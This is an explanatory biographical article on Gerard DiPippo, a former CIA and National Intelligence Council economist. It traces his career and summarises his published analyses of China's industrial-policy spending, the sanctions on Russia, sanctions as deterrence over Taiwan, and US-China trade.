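# Gerard DiPippo: career and publications of an analyst of China's economy

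## Who is Gerard DiPippo, and how did he become an intelligence analyst?

Gerard DiPippo is an American analyst of China's economy. He spent about eleven years in the US government, first at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and then at the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the US intelligence agencies. Since 2021 he has worked outside government, including at the research institutes RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and at Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company. By June 2026 he had joined Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, where he advises clients on China's economy, US-China relations, industrial policy and economic statecraft.

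| Dates | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| From 2008 | Research for banks | A small consulting firm in New York |
| 2010–2018 | Economic analyst, later senior economic analyst | CIA |
| 2018–early 2021 | Deputy national intelligence officer for economic issues | National Intelligence Council |
| From 2021; still there in February 2023 | Senior fellow, Economics Program | CSIS |
| By mid-2024 | Senior geoeconomics analyst | Bloomberg Economics |
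| By February 2025 | Associate director, China Research Center | RAND |
| By June 2026 | Analyst of China's economy and geopolitics | Eurasia Group |

From 2023 on, the dates given here are those on which a source places him in a job, which he may have started some months earlier. CSIS lists a report by him dated 23 February 2023. He was an analyst at Bloomberg when he recorded *Intensifying Economic Competition Between the U.S. and China*, an episode of the podcast The Sanctions Age from shortly after the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods in May 2024. RAND announced its China centre in December 2024, in *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research*, and he was on its staff by 20 February 2025, according to its newsletter *China's Economy*. His RAND author page, *Gerard DiPippo*, lists publications into 2026.

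Four terms come up throughout his work. Industrial policy is government support for chosen firms, industries or activities in pursuit of national goals. Geoeconomics is the study of how states use trade, finance and technology for political ends, and of how political conflict affects economies. Sanctions are legal limits on trade or finance with a country, firm or person, meant to punish, deter or weaken the target. Export controls bar the sale of certain goods and technology abroad, such as advanced chips, or require a license for it. Governments often use the two together. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves (a sanction) and cut off sales of many components (an export control). That summer, DiPippo cited anecdotes of Russian carmakers making cars without airbags or touchscreens.

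### From bank research to the CIA

Nearly everything public about how DiPippo got into intelligence comes from an August 2022 episode of the economics podcast Macro Musings. In the Mercatus Center's transcript, *Gerard DiPippo on the Russia Sanctions, Demographic Decline*, host David Beckworth welcomes him as the first former spy on the show. DiPippo immediately corrects him, saying he was an economic analyst.

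DiPippo finished college in 2008 with a double major in economics and philosophy; his biography at ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, names the college as Dartmouth. He then moved to New York for a consulting job that he described as "essentially research for banks". One of the firm's clients was the investment bank Lehman Brothers, whose bankruptcy in September 2008, a few months after he started, set off the worst phase of the financial crisis. The consulting firm was small and soon in dire financial trouble, and there were few other jobs in New York in 2009. "On a lark", DiPippo looked up the CIA, which he had always thought might be interesting. He knew nobody who worked there, but he applied online, waited about a year for his security clearance, and started in 2010.

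An archived CIA job notice from July 2009, *Economic Analyst*, gives a fair idea of what he was applying for, though he has not said which vacancy he answered. The salary ranged from $48,682 to $95,026. Applicants needed at least a bachelor's degree in economics or a related field and a grade average of 3.0 or better. They had to pass a medical and psychological exam, a polygraph interview and an extensive background investigation, which partly explains the year's wait. They also had to be careful whom they told. The agency had a "particular need" for economists who knew China, the Middle East or South Asia, and it also wanted specialists in international banking and financial markets. He had just spent a banking crisis doing research for banks, so he was a plausible candidate, whatever he thought of his chances. Within about five years of joining, he had worked on all three regions.

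### Analysis and policy

The CIA's directorate of operations recruits sources, collects secrets and runs covert actions. Its directorate of analysis, called the Directorate of Intelligence when DiPippo joined, uses what the collectors bring in to write assessments for the president and the executive branch. Beckworth asked about Jack Ryan, the CIA analyst in Tom Clancy's novels who often ends up in gunfights. DiPippo replied that analysts do get some overseas postings, but that the officers jumping out of helicopters almost certainly work elsewhere in the agency.

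The analysts do "all-source" analysis, which combines public and secret material. The public part includes statistics, government statements and budgets. To this they add human intelligence (what spies collect), signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and satellite imagery. To judge whether a government can keep paying its foreign debts, for example, an economist outside government would work from the published figures for reserves and borrowing. A CIA analyst would start from the same figures, but might also have a report on whether the finance ministry believes them.

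The work also extends beyond economics. Political, military and leadership analysts cover the same countries, and an economist who follows European debt, for example, has to learn a good deal about their subjects. People often asked DiPippo why the CIA employs economists. He answers that most governments have goals that are at least partly economic, so an analyst who ignores economics will misjudge where a country is heading and what leverage the United States has over it.

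DiPippo learned where an analyst's job stops in 2011, when the CIA lent him to the international affairs office of the US Treasury as part of a four-month training programme for junior analysts. Such loans, which officials call details, are common, and the Treasury is the natural choice for an economist. He worked there on the Middle East and Iran. At an early meeting, he used his research to answer the office director's questions, and the director then asked him, "What do we do about it?"

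DiPippo's first thought was that he was not supposed to answer that question. At the CIA he would have been right, because analysts there are meant to give their honest assessment and leave the decision to others. He says their role is often to tell powerful people what they may not want to hear. The CIA's brochure *Directorate of Analysis* also states that the agency does not make foreign policy. The Treasury does make policy. In DiPippo's view, its staff may be just as objective about the facts, but they also have aims to pursue, so a briefing there is incomplete if it only presents the facts.

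The rule is useful because an analyst who has recommended a policy has a stake in its success, and will find it harder to report later that it is failing. But it also means that the person who knows most about a problem may never say what should be done about it.

While at the Treasury, DiPippo also heard from a colleague about a talk on US monetary policy, a subject that fascinated him, and went without knowing who the speaker was. It was the economist Scott Sumner, who discussed the Great Depression and nominal GDP targeting. DiPippo told Beckworth that the talk converted him. Under the version that persuaded him, level targeting, a central bank tries to keep total spending in the economy, measured in current dollars, on a fixed growth path and makes up any shortfall afterwards. He remained interested in money and currencies, which are a recurring subject of his early public work.

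### South Asia, China and the National Intelligence Council

DiPippo's first assignment, on global economics, lasted two to two and a half years, including his time on loan to the Treasury. He then spent about two years on South Asia. In 2015 he was looking at the Chinese stock market and thought, "I should probably work China." Share prices in Shanghai had more than doubled in the twelve months to June, then fell by nearly a third in under four weeks while the authorities tried one measure after another to stop the slide. He moved to the agency's East Asia office and has worked mostly on China ever since.

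In 2018 DiPippo became deputy national intelligence officer for economic issues at the National Intelligence Council. The council was established in 1979 and is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which leads the US intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Who We Are* calls it a bridge between the intelligence and policy communities. Its national intelligence officers are the senior experts on a region or subject. According to ChinaFile, DiPippo led the intelligence agencies' economic analysis of East Asia.

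A later ODNI job notice describes a post close to the one DiPippo had held, though not necessarily the same one. The job is to support the national intelligence officer for economic issues, with a focus on China. The officer manages the drafting of National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgments, and acts as an "honest broker" when the agencies disagree, fairly presenting views that he or she may think wrong. The officer also checks the economic items in the president's daily brief, prepares background papers before Oval Office briefings and National Security Council meetings, and briefs members of Congress. He or she also keeps up contacts with academics and business people so that the agencies hear from outside experts.

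DiPippo worked at the council from 2018 to early 2021, during the US-China trade war. The Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, China retaliated, and throughout this period he worked on little besides China "because that was the priority". He has said that he gave some "amazing, ridiculous" briefings and met a variety of officials, but has declined to give details.

He has said more about how Washington's thinking changed in those years. "Economic security is national security" had become a mantra by 2022, and he reads it as an attempt to connect security officials at the Pentagon and the CIA with economic policymakers at the Treasury and among the president's economic advisers, two groups that had barely talked to each other. That separation was hard to keep up once America's chief rival was also one of its largest trading partners. An economist with security clearance and a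 knowledge of China was useful to both groups, and the jobs he has held since leaving all depend on the same combination.

Outsiders cannot judge the quality of his analysis in these years, because no one has publicly identified any piece of work that he wrote or oversaw in government, and the council's main products carry the agencies' joint view in any case. The available evidence is his own account and a handful of official biographies. The biographies from ChinaFile, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the podcast Macro Hive (2022) share whole sentences, so they probably come from a single text. Almost the only difference is that two of them put his time in intelligence at "nearly" eleven years. They match what he told Beckworth about the subjects he covered at the CIA and his dates at the council.

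### Why he left

By his own account, DiPippo loved intelligence work but left because he "wanted to be more public, and to try something else". As an intelligence officer, he was "absolutely forbidden" to talk to journalists or appear on a podcast. He moved to CSIS in 2021, and a year later he told Beckworth how much he had come to value open sources and talking to people.

In the interview, DiPippo drew on his conversations with companies when Beckworth raised an argument by the economist Michael Dooley and two co-authors, who think that sanctions strengthen the dollar. In their account, a country's dollar reserves work like collateral, and foreign companies feel safer investing in China because Beijing knows that Washington could seize its reserves if it misbehaved. DiPippo objected that the United States freezes reserves over wars and human rights abuses, and would not normally do so over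 China's unfair treatment of an investor, which is what investors worry about. He had also been talking to companies since the invasion of Ukraine, and many were startled to learn that sanctions on that scale were possible, so they can hardly have been counting on them when they went into China twenty years earlier. Conversations are weak evidence about decisions that old, and he said he would like to see something more empirical. Still, he agreed with Dooley that the dollar would stay dominant.

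He could now also answer the question that had stumped him at the Treasury. He told Beckworth that the US government had talked a great deal about weak points in its supply chains but had done little about them through industrial policy. He advised concentrating on key inputs and on military equipment that the country might need in a severe crisis, and not trying to protect the supply of consumer goods, which are too many to manage. He favoured much higher immigration, partly because a larger population would add to American power. He doubted that the Chinese Communist Party plans far ahead and does it well. He cited the one-child policy, which Beijing had relaxed to two children only five or six years before, although he thought the damage should have been obvious two decades earlier.

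## What did he publish at CSIS?

When he talked to Beckworth, DiPippo was a senior fellow in the Economics Program at CSIS. Most of his publications there are about either how much China spends on industrial policy or whether sanctions like those on Russia could deter China from attacking Taiwan.

### Adding up China's industrial policy

In *Red Ink*, DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy (2022) set out to estimate how much China spends on industrial policy each year, in dollars and as a share of GDP. Economists had written a good deal about whether industrial policy works, and some had counted the subsidies to a single industry, such as semiconductors, but hardly anyone had tried to total a country's spending. The Chinese government publishes very little of the data needed to do this for China. Ilaria Mazzocco was a fellow in CSIS's programme on Chinese business and economics, which Scott Kennedy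 headed. Kennedy edited the report with Matthew Goodman, CSIS's senior vice president for economics, and the US State Department funded it. DiPippo and Mazzocco presented the results at the CSIS launch on 24 May 2022.

Their total depends heavily on two decisions about what to count. They wanted to measure only support for particular firms or industries, so they left out roads, schools, farm subsidies and general help for small businesses. They kept research tax credits, which are open to everyone, because research-heavy industries collect a disproportionate share. Where the state lends or invests, they counted only the advantage to the firm. If a state bank lends a company 100 million yuan at 4 percent, and the company would otherwise have paid 5 percent, the support is 1 million yuan a year.

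For China, they started with the accounts of companies listed on stock exchanges, which disclose the subsidies and tax refunds they receive. They took the ratio of subsidies to sales at listed state-owned firms and applied it to the sales of all state-owned firms, which gave 304 billion yuan for 2019. They could not do the same for private firms, because Beijing does not publish those firms' total revenue, so they added only the subsidies that listed private firms had reported. That brought direct subsidies to 437 billion yuan, or about $63 billion. The same method gave $59 billion for tax refunds. They then added separate estimates of state support for business research and reduced the other two items to avoid counting the same money twice.

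Cheap credit is the largest and most debatable item. State-owned firms in China borrow more cheaply than private ones, mainly because lenders expect the government to back the debt. DiPippo and his co-authors estimated the discount at 1.4 percentage points on bonds and 0.5 points on bank loans. They multiplied these by what state-owned firms owed, added a small amount for export loans, and got 509 billion yuan, or $74 billion. They concede that this discount is not industrial policy in the narrow sense, but they used it because Chinese banks do not disclose which loans serve policy goals. Their figure is about half of a similar estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

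The estimate for state investment funds depends heavily on a single assumption. A government guidance fund is a Chinese state-backed investment fund that buys stakes in firms in favoured industries. By the end of 2020 there were 1,851 of them, with targets totalling 11.5 trillion yuan, though they had raised only about half of that. A fund may take some years to invest its money, so DiPippo and his co-authors used a three-year average of the sums raised, about 700 billion yuan a year. A fund subsidises a company only if it pays more than the market price for its shares, and nobody knows how much the funds overpay, because most of the companies are unlisted and have no market price. DiPippo and his co-authors assumed 10 percent, in China and everywhere else, and arrived at 70 billion yuan, or about $10 billion. Assuming 20 percent would double the figure. Someone who thinks private investors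 would never have put up the money might count all 700 billion, which is about 0.7 percent of China's GDP.

The Chinese total also includes three items that DiPippo and his co-authors left out of the international comparison: land that local governments sell to firms below the market price, bills that state-owned firms are slow to pay, and swaps of bank debt for shares. In 2019, state-owned firms owed their suppliers at least 7 trillion yuan, net. Borrowing that much from banks at the average rate would have cost the firms 430 billion yuan in interest. DiPippo and his co-authors counted only 38 billion, the value of state-owned firms' usual discount on a loan of that size.

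| Support in 2019 | China, $ billion | China, % of GDP | South Korea, % of GDP | United States, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies | 53.9 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Research tax breaks | 10.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Other state support for business research | 9.4 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Other tax breaks | 54.7 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Cheap credit | 73.6 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| State investment funds | 10.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
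| Land, unpaid bills and debt swaps | 36.0 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Total | 247.7 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.39 |

China's $248 billion was slightly more than its estimated defence spending that year, and about three times the American total of $84 billion. As a share of GDP, South Korea came second, followed by France (0.55 percent), Japan (0.50), Germany and Taiwan (0.41 each), the United States and Brazil (0.33).

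China's top ranking is more certain than its exact share. Without land, unpaid bills and debt swaps, its share is 1.48 percent, still more than twice South Korea's. Without cheap credit as well, it falls to 0.96 percent, which is still above South Korea's 0.67 percent with cheap credit included. For the other seven economies, DiPippo and his co-authors used budgets, trade notifications and development banks' annual reports. Where they could not separate targeted support from general support, they usually counted both, which if anything narrows the gap with China.

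The 1.73 percent figure is best treated as a minimum because it leaves out subsidies to unlisted private firms, protection from foreign competition, and the informal guidance that officials give to banks and investors. It also leaves out government procurement, which DiPippo and his coauthors thought might be the most important omission.

### Kennedy's higher estimate and the sequel

Four months later Kennedy gave a much higher estimate of his own. Again using 2019 data, he told The Wire China, an online magazine, that China might be spending about 4.9 percent of GDP, or $700 billion a year. *Big Spender* (Chen 2022) attributes most of the increase to higher values for the financial tools, such as guidance funds and cheap credit for state-owned firms. Kennedy also added procurement, which mattered for electric vehicles because government departments accounted for more than 40 percent of sales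 in China between 2009 and 2017.

The figures in *Red Ink* illustrate how easily the total can grow. Counting the full interest on unpaid bills adds 0.4 percentage points. Doubling the credit discount, to match the IMF's estimate, adds about 0.5, and counting everything the guidance funds invest adds more than 0.6. Together, these changes bring China's total to about 3.3 percent, before any procurement. These are not Kennedy's own calculations, but they involve the same kinds of choices.

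His comparison with the United States may overstate the gap. Chen reports that China's spending was about twelve times America's, which is roughly 4.9 divided by the original American figure of 0.39. If Kennedy did not adjust the American figure, the ratio is too high, because the US government also buys a great deal from American companies.

Three IMF economists, Daniel Garcia-Macia, Siddharth Kothari and Yifan Tao, later estimated the cost of China's industrial policy at 4.4 percent of GDP as of 2023, according to the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*. Their total is close to Kennedy's, but the breakdown differs. Their largest item is cash subsidies, at 2.0 percent of GDP, compared with 0.38 percent in *Red Ink*. There is decent support for a total well above 1.73 percent, but much less agreement on where the money goes.

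Kennedy and Ryan Featherston wrote the sequel, *More Red Ink*, without DiPippo. In early December 2026, CSIS had not yet released it but planned to launch it on 8 December. They argue that China is still the largest spender but that other economies have gradually narrowed its lead, in what they call an arms race.

DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy had expected friction because China's five-year plan for 2021–25 aimed to stabilize manufacturing's share of the economy, while people usually spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer. They reasoned that the rest of the world would have to buy the extra goods if Chinese households did not. DiPippo returned to the same policy system in RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (2026). By then, Beijing was shifting from direct spending toward mandates, whose costs are harder to estimate.

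### What sanctions did to Russia

The sanctions on Russia in 2022 were the most comprehensive against a major economy in more than seventy years, and people in Washington soon began asking what similar measures would do to China. DiPippo thought they should also ask whether the West would ever take such measures against China. His sole-authored CSIS commentary, *Deterrence First* (2022), divides the Russian case into three phases based on what Western governments were trying to achieve.

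Before the invasion of Ukraine, Western governments threatened sanctions to deter Vladimir Putin from attacking. After he attacked, they hoped to destabilize Russia with a financial crisis that would turn the oligarchs, and perhaps the public, against the war. When the Russian banks recovered, they tried instead to wear down Russia's ability to keep fighting, largely by cutting off technology and industrial parts.

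DiPippo wrote about the Russian sanctions again that year in *Strangling the Bear?*, and then at length in *Bearing the Brunt* (DiPippo and Palazzi 2023), written with Andrea Leonard Palazzi, a research associate in the same programme. Moscow had stopped publishing its trade statistics, so they added up what 51 other countries reported selling to Russia and buying from it.

By this reckoning, Russian imports fell by half in the first three months of the war compared with the previous three months, but had nearly returned to their prewar level by the end of the year. They totalled $223 billion in 2022, down from $294 billion. EU sales to Russia fell by 40 percent and American sales by 73 percent, while Chinese sales rose by 13 percent and Turkish sales by 62 percent. The method probably misses some imports, because goods routed through a third country count only if that country reports sending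 them on to Russia. EU machinery exports to Russia's neighbours were abnormally high at the end of 2022, which suggested that some goods were reaching Russia this way.

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025) later used Russian customs data in *Trade Sanctions* and found that imports of the sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned their sale fell by 55 percent. This fits with a recovery in total imports, since a Russian factory that could no longer buy a German machine might buy a Chinese one. The replacement might well be worse, which trade totals do not show.

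The money came mostly from oil and gas. Moscow takes more than half of what Russia earns from exporting them, and in 2022 it collected about $170 billion. That kept the budget deficit to about 2.3 percent of GDP in the first year of a major war. The central bank had lost the use of roughly $300 billion of its $630 billion in reserves, but new export earnings made up for much of the loss. DiPippo and Palazzi concluded from this that the flow of trade and finance matters more to a country under sanctions than the stock of savings that others can freeze.

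Early forecasts had Russia's economy shrinking by 10 to 15 percent in 2022, but it shrank by 2.1 percent, according to official figures. DiPippo and Palazzi concluded that sanctions were slowly weakening the economy and would probably not deliver a "knockout blow". They compared the sanctions to the Allied bombing of Germany and Japan, which wore down the enemy's economy but, like most attempts to break a country's will by punishment, had a poor record of ending the fighting. Car production had fallen by about 61 percent, while military industries held up the overall figure for industrial output. DiPippo and Palazzi were still too pessimistic about the near future. They thought stagnation was the best Russia could expect, but war spending drove growth of more than 3 percent in 2023, according to official figures.

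### Could sanctions deter China?

DiPippo argues that destabilization and degradation take time, so they are useful only if the victim can hold out in the meantime. Ukraine receives weapons across its land borders with friendly countries. Taiwan is an island that the Chinese navy would try to blockade, so supplying it would be like supplying Ukraine only through the Black Sea. He concludes that deterrence, which failed with Russia, is the only goal that makes sense for Taiwan.

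DiPippo was at first fairly open to the idea that deterrence had failed because the West had not properly threatened Russia with sanctions. Before the invasion of Ukraine, the White House had suggested that it would not immediately cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments, and nobody publicly discussed freezing the Russian central bank's reserves. Western governments went on to do both. In 2022 DiPippo wrote that a stronger warning might plausibly have affected Putin's thinking, but by February 2023 he and Palazzi were more doubtful. Russian officials had reportedly briefed Putin a month before the war on what sanctions might do, and their forecasts were worse than what later happened. Putin went ahead anyway, apparently because he expected to win before the West could organize itself.

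Threatening China with sanctions is harder still, because they would be so expensive to impose. China's economy was ten times the size of Russia's in 2021, and its banks had 33 times the assets. Foreign banks had nearly $1.4 trillion in claims on China, against $121 billion on Russia. Many Western companies make their goods in China and could not quickly move. DiPippo and Palazzi thought that a sanctions regime might have to exempt more trade than it covered to avoid massive disruption worldwide. Western leaders had already balked at cutting off Russian energy because they feared inflation, and Beijing could see that. China does depend on foreign technology, imported food and fuel, and dollars, but sanctions that cut off its access to them would also hurt the countries imposing them.

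DiPippo developed the argument with Jude Blanchette, who held CSIS's chair in China studies and later also moved to RAND. In *Sunk Costs*, they distinguish general deterrence, which operates constantly, from immediate deterrence, which has to work in a crisis. Chinese analysts already assume that the United States would impose sanctions in a war over Taiwan, and that assumption probably helps to keep the peace from day to day. But if Xi Jinping decided to attack anyway, he would already have expected the sanctions and would learn nothing new when the United States imposed them.

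To change his mind at that point, the West would have to impose sanctions earlier and more severe than he expected, for example by freezing the Chinese central bank's reserves before any invasion. Few allies would agree to start a global financial crisis over an invasion that had not happened yet. Beijing might also avoid a clear provocation by beginning with a partial "quarantine" of Taiwan or a staged incident at sea. Once a war had started, the loss of shipping and Taiwanese chips might do so much damage that sanctions would hardly matter.

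Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, had more faith in sanctions. He co-sponsored a bill that would require a broad set of them if China invaded Taiwan. DiPippo and Blanchette quote his claim that the United States would then "not hesitate to respond with crippling and comprehensive economic sanctions". There is a good case for such a law, based partly on DiPippo's own work. If Western governments threatened Putin with less than they later imposed, and if Beijing doubts that they would accept the economic damage from sanctions on China, then an advance commitment could help. A president deciding in a crisis, with markets falling, may well back down. There is also some evidence that the threat of sanctions affects Chinese behaviour. DiPippo and Palazzi thought that Chinese firms' apparent reluctance to give Russia lethal aid showed a fear of American penalties, although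 some Chinese defence firms had reportedly sold Russia goods with military uses.

DiPippo and Blanchette welcomed the attention to sanctions but doubted that political leaders would firmly commit themselves to imposing them. They also argued that publishing the details would help Beijing prepare and that an American law could not commit Europe or Japan. Their objections are most convincing for a quarantine or a staged incident, where governments would argue for weeks about whether China had crossed a line. They are weaker for an open invasion, which the bill covers. Nobody outside Beijing knows how severe its leaders expect the sanctions to be, and if they expect mild ones, a law might change that expectation. DiPippo and Blanchette would probably answer that this hardly matters without a credible military threat, since they think Xi could disregard sanctions if he expected a quick victory.

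CSIS announced *Bearing the Brunt* as the first of three reports. Of the other two, one was to examine how far the Chinese and American economies depend on each other, and the other was to work through particular Taiwan crises and consider when to impose sanctions. It is unclear whether either came out. By mid-2024 DiPippo had left for Bloomberg.

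## What did he work on at Bloomberg Economics and in his first year at RAND?

DiPippo was still at Bloomberg Economics at the end of October 2024. Judging by his public appearances, as a senior geoeconomics analyst there he studied how tariffs, export controls and industrial policy were affecting China and the United States. Little of his work there is public because much of what Bloomberg Economics publishes is behind a paywall.

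In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, 10 percent of global GDP. The subject was close to DiPippo's work at CSIS, but it is unclear whether he worked on the estimate. According to the version in The Columbian, the analysts modelled the loss of Taiwanese chips, new trade barriers and a shock to financial markets. They assumed that factories would cut output in line with the chips they lost. In a war, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics would fall by 85 percent, and production of cars and home electronics, which use older chips, by 62 percent. If production of everything that uses those chips stopped, the cost would rise to 14 percent of GDP. The analysts accepted that the cost could also be lower, since firms might find substitutes. A blockade without a war would cost about half as much, $5 trillion,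 according to MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024). Estimates this large support the view DiPippo and Blanchette had taken at CSIS, that sanctions would hardly matter once a war had begun.

### Made in China 2025

DiPippo worked on Bloomberg's October 2024 assessment of Made in China 2025, the plan Beijing announced in 2015 to lead the world in ten strategic sectors, from electric cars to aviation. The main article, Bloomberg's *U.S. Efforts to Contain Xi’s Push for Tech Supremacy Are Faltering* (2024), is bylined only "Bloomberg News". But a podcast episode from the next day, Bloomberg's *Years of Restrictions Didn't Slow China's Quest for Tech Dominance* (2024), names DiPippo and the correspondent Rebecca Choong Wilkins as members of the team.

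The team tracked 13 technologies. Choong Wilkins told Bloomberg (2024) that China led the world in five of them (solar panels, drones, graphene, high-speed rail and electric vehicles) and was catching up fast in seven more. The plan deserves less credit than this suggests, because the team judged that China already led in solar panels, drones and graphene in 2015. Neither she nor DiPippo explained on air how the team decided who was leading.

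DiPippo thought the individual targets mattered less than the general direction. Most of the targets people quote come from a companion volume, the Green Book, which has more than 250, and officials wrote over 400 related documents. Around 2019 Beijing realised that the slogan was alarming the West and largely stopped using it, but moved many of the goals into its five-year plan for 2021–25.

Electric vehicles were his best example of success, since China had done better than its own planners forecast. He said subsidies were "not the secret sauce", because China had always had them. With electric cars, the government gave the purchase credit to any eligible maker and let buyers decide which cars were good. But he thought China was much worse at getting rid of unsuccessful companies, and many of its solar-panel makers were selling at a loss. He also thought the government guidance funds, which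 he had tried to value in *Red Ink*, had slowed after about five years, partly because their returns were disappointing.

Chips were the hardest case to judge. DiPippo thought that US export controls had clearly slowed China's access to the most advanced chips but had also helped Beijing get Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. In his words, the United States was "imposing import substitution on China". Many of those companies would have preferred foreign chips, which were sometimes cheaper or better, but they had good reason to look for Chinese suppliers after Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. Filings by SMIC, China's main chip foundry, show that the subsidies it received rose after 2019.

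In 2023 Huawei launched a phone with a seven-nanometre chip, which suggested that SMIC was only four or five years behind the leading chipmakers. But shortly before the podcast, Bloomberg reported that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC might have been supplying Huawei through an intermediary. DiPippo said that if the report was true, the controls had leaked, but it also suggested that China could not make the chips itself. He thought the main obstacle was that China, as far as anyone knew, could not build the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

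He had a lower opinion of tariffs, which he compared to a sledgehammer. A tariff on steel protects American steelmakers, but it also makes American factories more expensive to build. He saw more promise in industrial policy. In April 2025, he, Benjamin Lenain and another RAND colleague wrote a commentary on what the United States could learn from China's industrial policy.

### The new economy and the old

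By February 2025 DiPippo had moved to RAND's new China Research Center, set up to study China's domestic politics, its economy and the nonmilitary side of its competition with the United States. Its director was Jude Blanchette, with whom he had written about Taiwan at CSIS. The two wrote about Taiwan again in a March commentary, and when DiPippo (2025) posted it, he wrote that the island was nervous and had good reason to be. He was acting associate director by 30 April, according to NSI's *Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old* (2025), and associate director by the time Thomas introduced him in *Yao Yang on China's Era of "Correction" (Part 1)*, that autumn or later.

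His first major piece at RAND was a February commentary, "Focus on the New Economy, Not the Old". At the time, some people said China's economy was in decline: property had collapsed, local governments were struggling with debt, and GDP was no longer catching up with America's. Others said China was becoming an industrial and technological giant. DiPippo argued that both were true, because the booming industries were too small to make up for weakness in the rest of the economy. He warned Western policymakers, in a line quoted by RAND, against "conflating an economically slowing China with an industrially and technologically weaker China".

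Suppose, for example, that a fifth of an economy grows by 10 percent a year and the rest by 3 percent. The whole economy then grows by 4.4 percent, and the slow part contributes more of that growth than the fast part. If the slow part stops growing, total growth falls to 2 percent, even though the fast part still grows by 10 percent.

*Focus on the New, Not the Old* (DiPippo 2025), a set of slides for a talk in April, uses the Chinese statistics bureau's definition of the new economy, which covers new industries, new forms of business and new business models. By that definition, the new economy contributed less to growth than the old economy did. *China's Emerging Economic Engine* (Miao 2026) makes a similar argument and puts the new economy's growth at about 10 percent a year from 2016 to 2024. The property collapse was much larger by comparison, with sales of newly built property falling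 from 16 percent of GDP in mid-2021 to 5 percent in early 2025.

The slides also help explain why DiPippo did not blame China's ageing population alone. Ageing takes decades, but the shortfall in new urban jobs came suddenly. He saw debt as another slow problem, and as money that China mostly owes to itself.

He was fairly cautious about the strength of China's new economy. In 2023 China's share of world exports was highest in rare-earth magnets, solar panels and lithium-ion batteries. Its share of world exports of chips, wind turbines, industrial robots and commercial aircraft was lower than its share of all goods exports. High-tech goods made up only a small part of its trade surplus, and its factory workers were still far less productive than American ones.

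The political economist Yuen Yuen Ang had already questioned this kind of argument in Project Syndicate in September 2024. She agreed that the new economy could not soon replace the old one, but doubted that the two could diverge for long. Moving to a high-tech economy takes money for industrial policy, retraining and a safety net, which comes from growth and healthy public finances. Weak demand at home also leaves companies with unsold electric cars, and exporting them annoys other countries.

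The investment figures so far support DiPippo's view. Between 2019 and 2024, investment grew fastest in electrical machinery and electronics, even though local governments lost much of their income from land sales during part of that period. But Ang's point is about the longer run, and the loss-making solar companies DiPippo had mentioned at Bloomberg are an early sign that a weak economy can hurt the strong industries too.

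### What the trade war showed

In June 2025, DiPippo and Lenain asked in a RAND commentary what the tariff fight between the United States and China had shown about China's economy (RAND, 2025). President Trump had announced new tariffs that April, China had retaliated, and within days the rates on both sides were high enough to stop most trade. The two governments backed down in Geneva on 12 May.

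They used a method from Australia's central bank to compare the two countries' leverage over each other, product by product, using 2024 trade figures. They counted China as having leverage in a product if it supplied more than half of America's imports and sold less than half of its own exports to America. About 40 percent of China's $525 billion of exports to the United States met this test, or roughly $210 billion, including smartphones, laptops and lithium-ion batteries. Only 12 percent of America's $164 billion of exports to China met the equivalent test, or roughly $20 billion.

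Market share is a useful first measure of leverage, but an imperfect one. America could do without Chinese toys for longer than its carmakers could do without Chinese magnets, yet magnets make up little of the total in dollars. DiPippo and Lenain recognised that China had done more damage by holding back rare earths and magnets than by cutting its imports. They thought China's most acute weakness was its reliance on American technology, such as software.

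DiPippo and Lenain also thought China could survive the loss of the American market. Its direct goods exports to the United States were worth about 3 percent of GDP, and private analysts expected a lasting near-embargo to cut Chinese GDP by about 2.5 percent and cost up to 16 million jobs, which was less damage than the property collapse had done. The timing was bad, though, because domestic demand was already weak and Beijing was struggling to offset it. Still, they expected politics to decide the matter and doubted that Beijing would back down on its own.

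DiPippo developed this in "Changing Course in a Storm", a long article that China Leadership Monitor (2025) published on 31 August. He argued that Beijing had met the tariffs with "calculated restraint" and exporters were coping by finding other customers. Pei (2025), the journal's editor, suggested in *Editor's Note* that this resilience may have given Xi Jinping the confidence to stay calm.

### Where did the lost exports go?

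China may sell less to the United States and more to Vietnam for several reasons. Chinese companies may be selling Vietnamese customers the goods that Americans no longer buy, which economists call trade diversion. They may be sending the goods to America through Vietnam to avoid US tariffs, which is called transshipment. Or Vietnam may be buying more from China for reasons unrelated to the tariffs.

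DiPippo estimated that Chinese exporters had found new markets for about 80 percent of the sales they lost in the United States, and that transshipment was low. The Hinrich Foundation, which published a version of the analysis in September, gave the second-quarter figure as 82 percent, with Southeast Asia and Europe as the main destinations. DiPippo added the July data and reached the same conclusion. In July he had also estimated that at most 34 percent of the second-quarter rise in exports to Southeast Asia could have been diverted from the United States.

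The two percentages are consistent because the 80 percent is a share of the sales China lost in America, while the 34 percent is a share of its gains in Southeast Asia, where sales were growing anyway.

DiPippo's posts give these results without the calculations, but analysts usually make such estimates by matching products. *Washington’s $70 Billion in Lost Protection*, published by the Coalition for Prosperous America, a group that favours tariffs, looks for products that China is selling less of to America and more of to a third country. Suppose Chinese sales of chairs to America fall by $100 million, while sales to Vietnam rise by $60 million for chairs and $200 million for phones. If phone sales to America have not fallen, only the chairs can be diverted trade, so at most $60 million of the $260 million increase, or 23 percent, was diverted. The true figure may be lower, since Vietnam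 might have bought more chairs anyway. Finding transshipment also requires checking whether Vietnam is selling more chairs to America.

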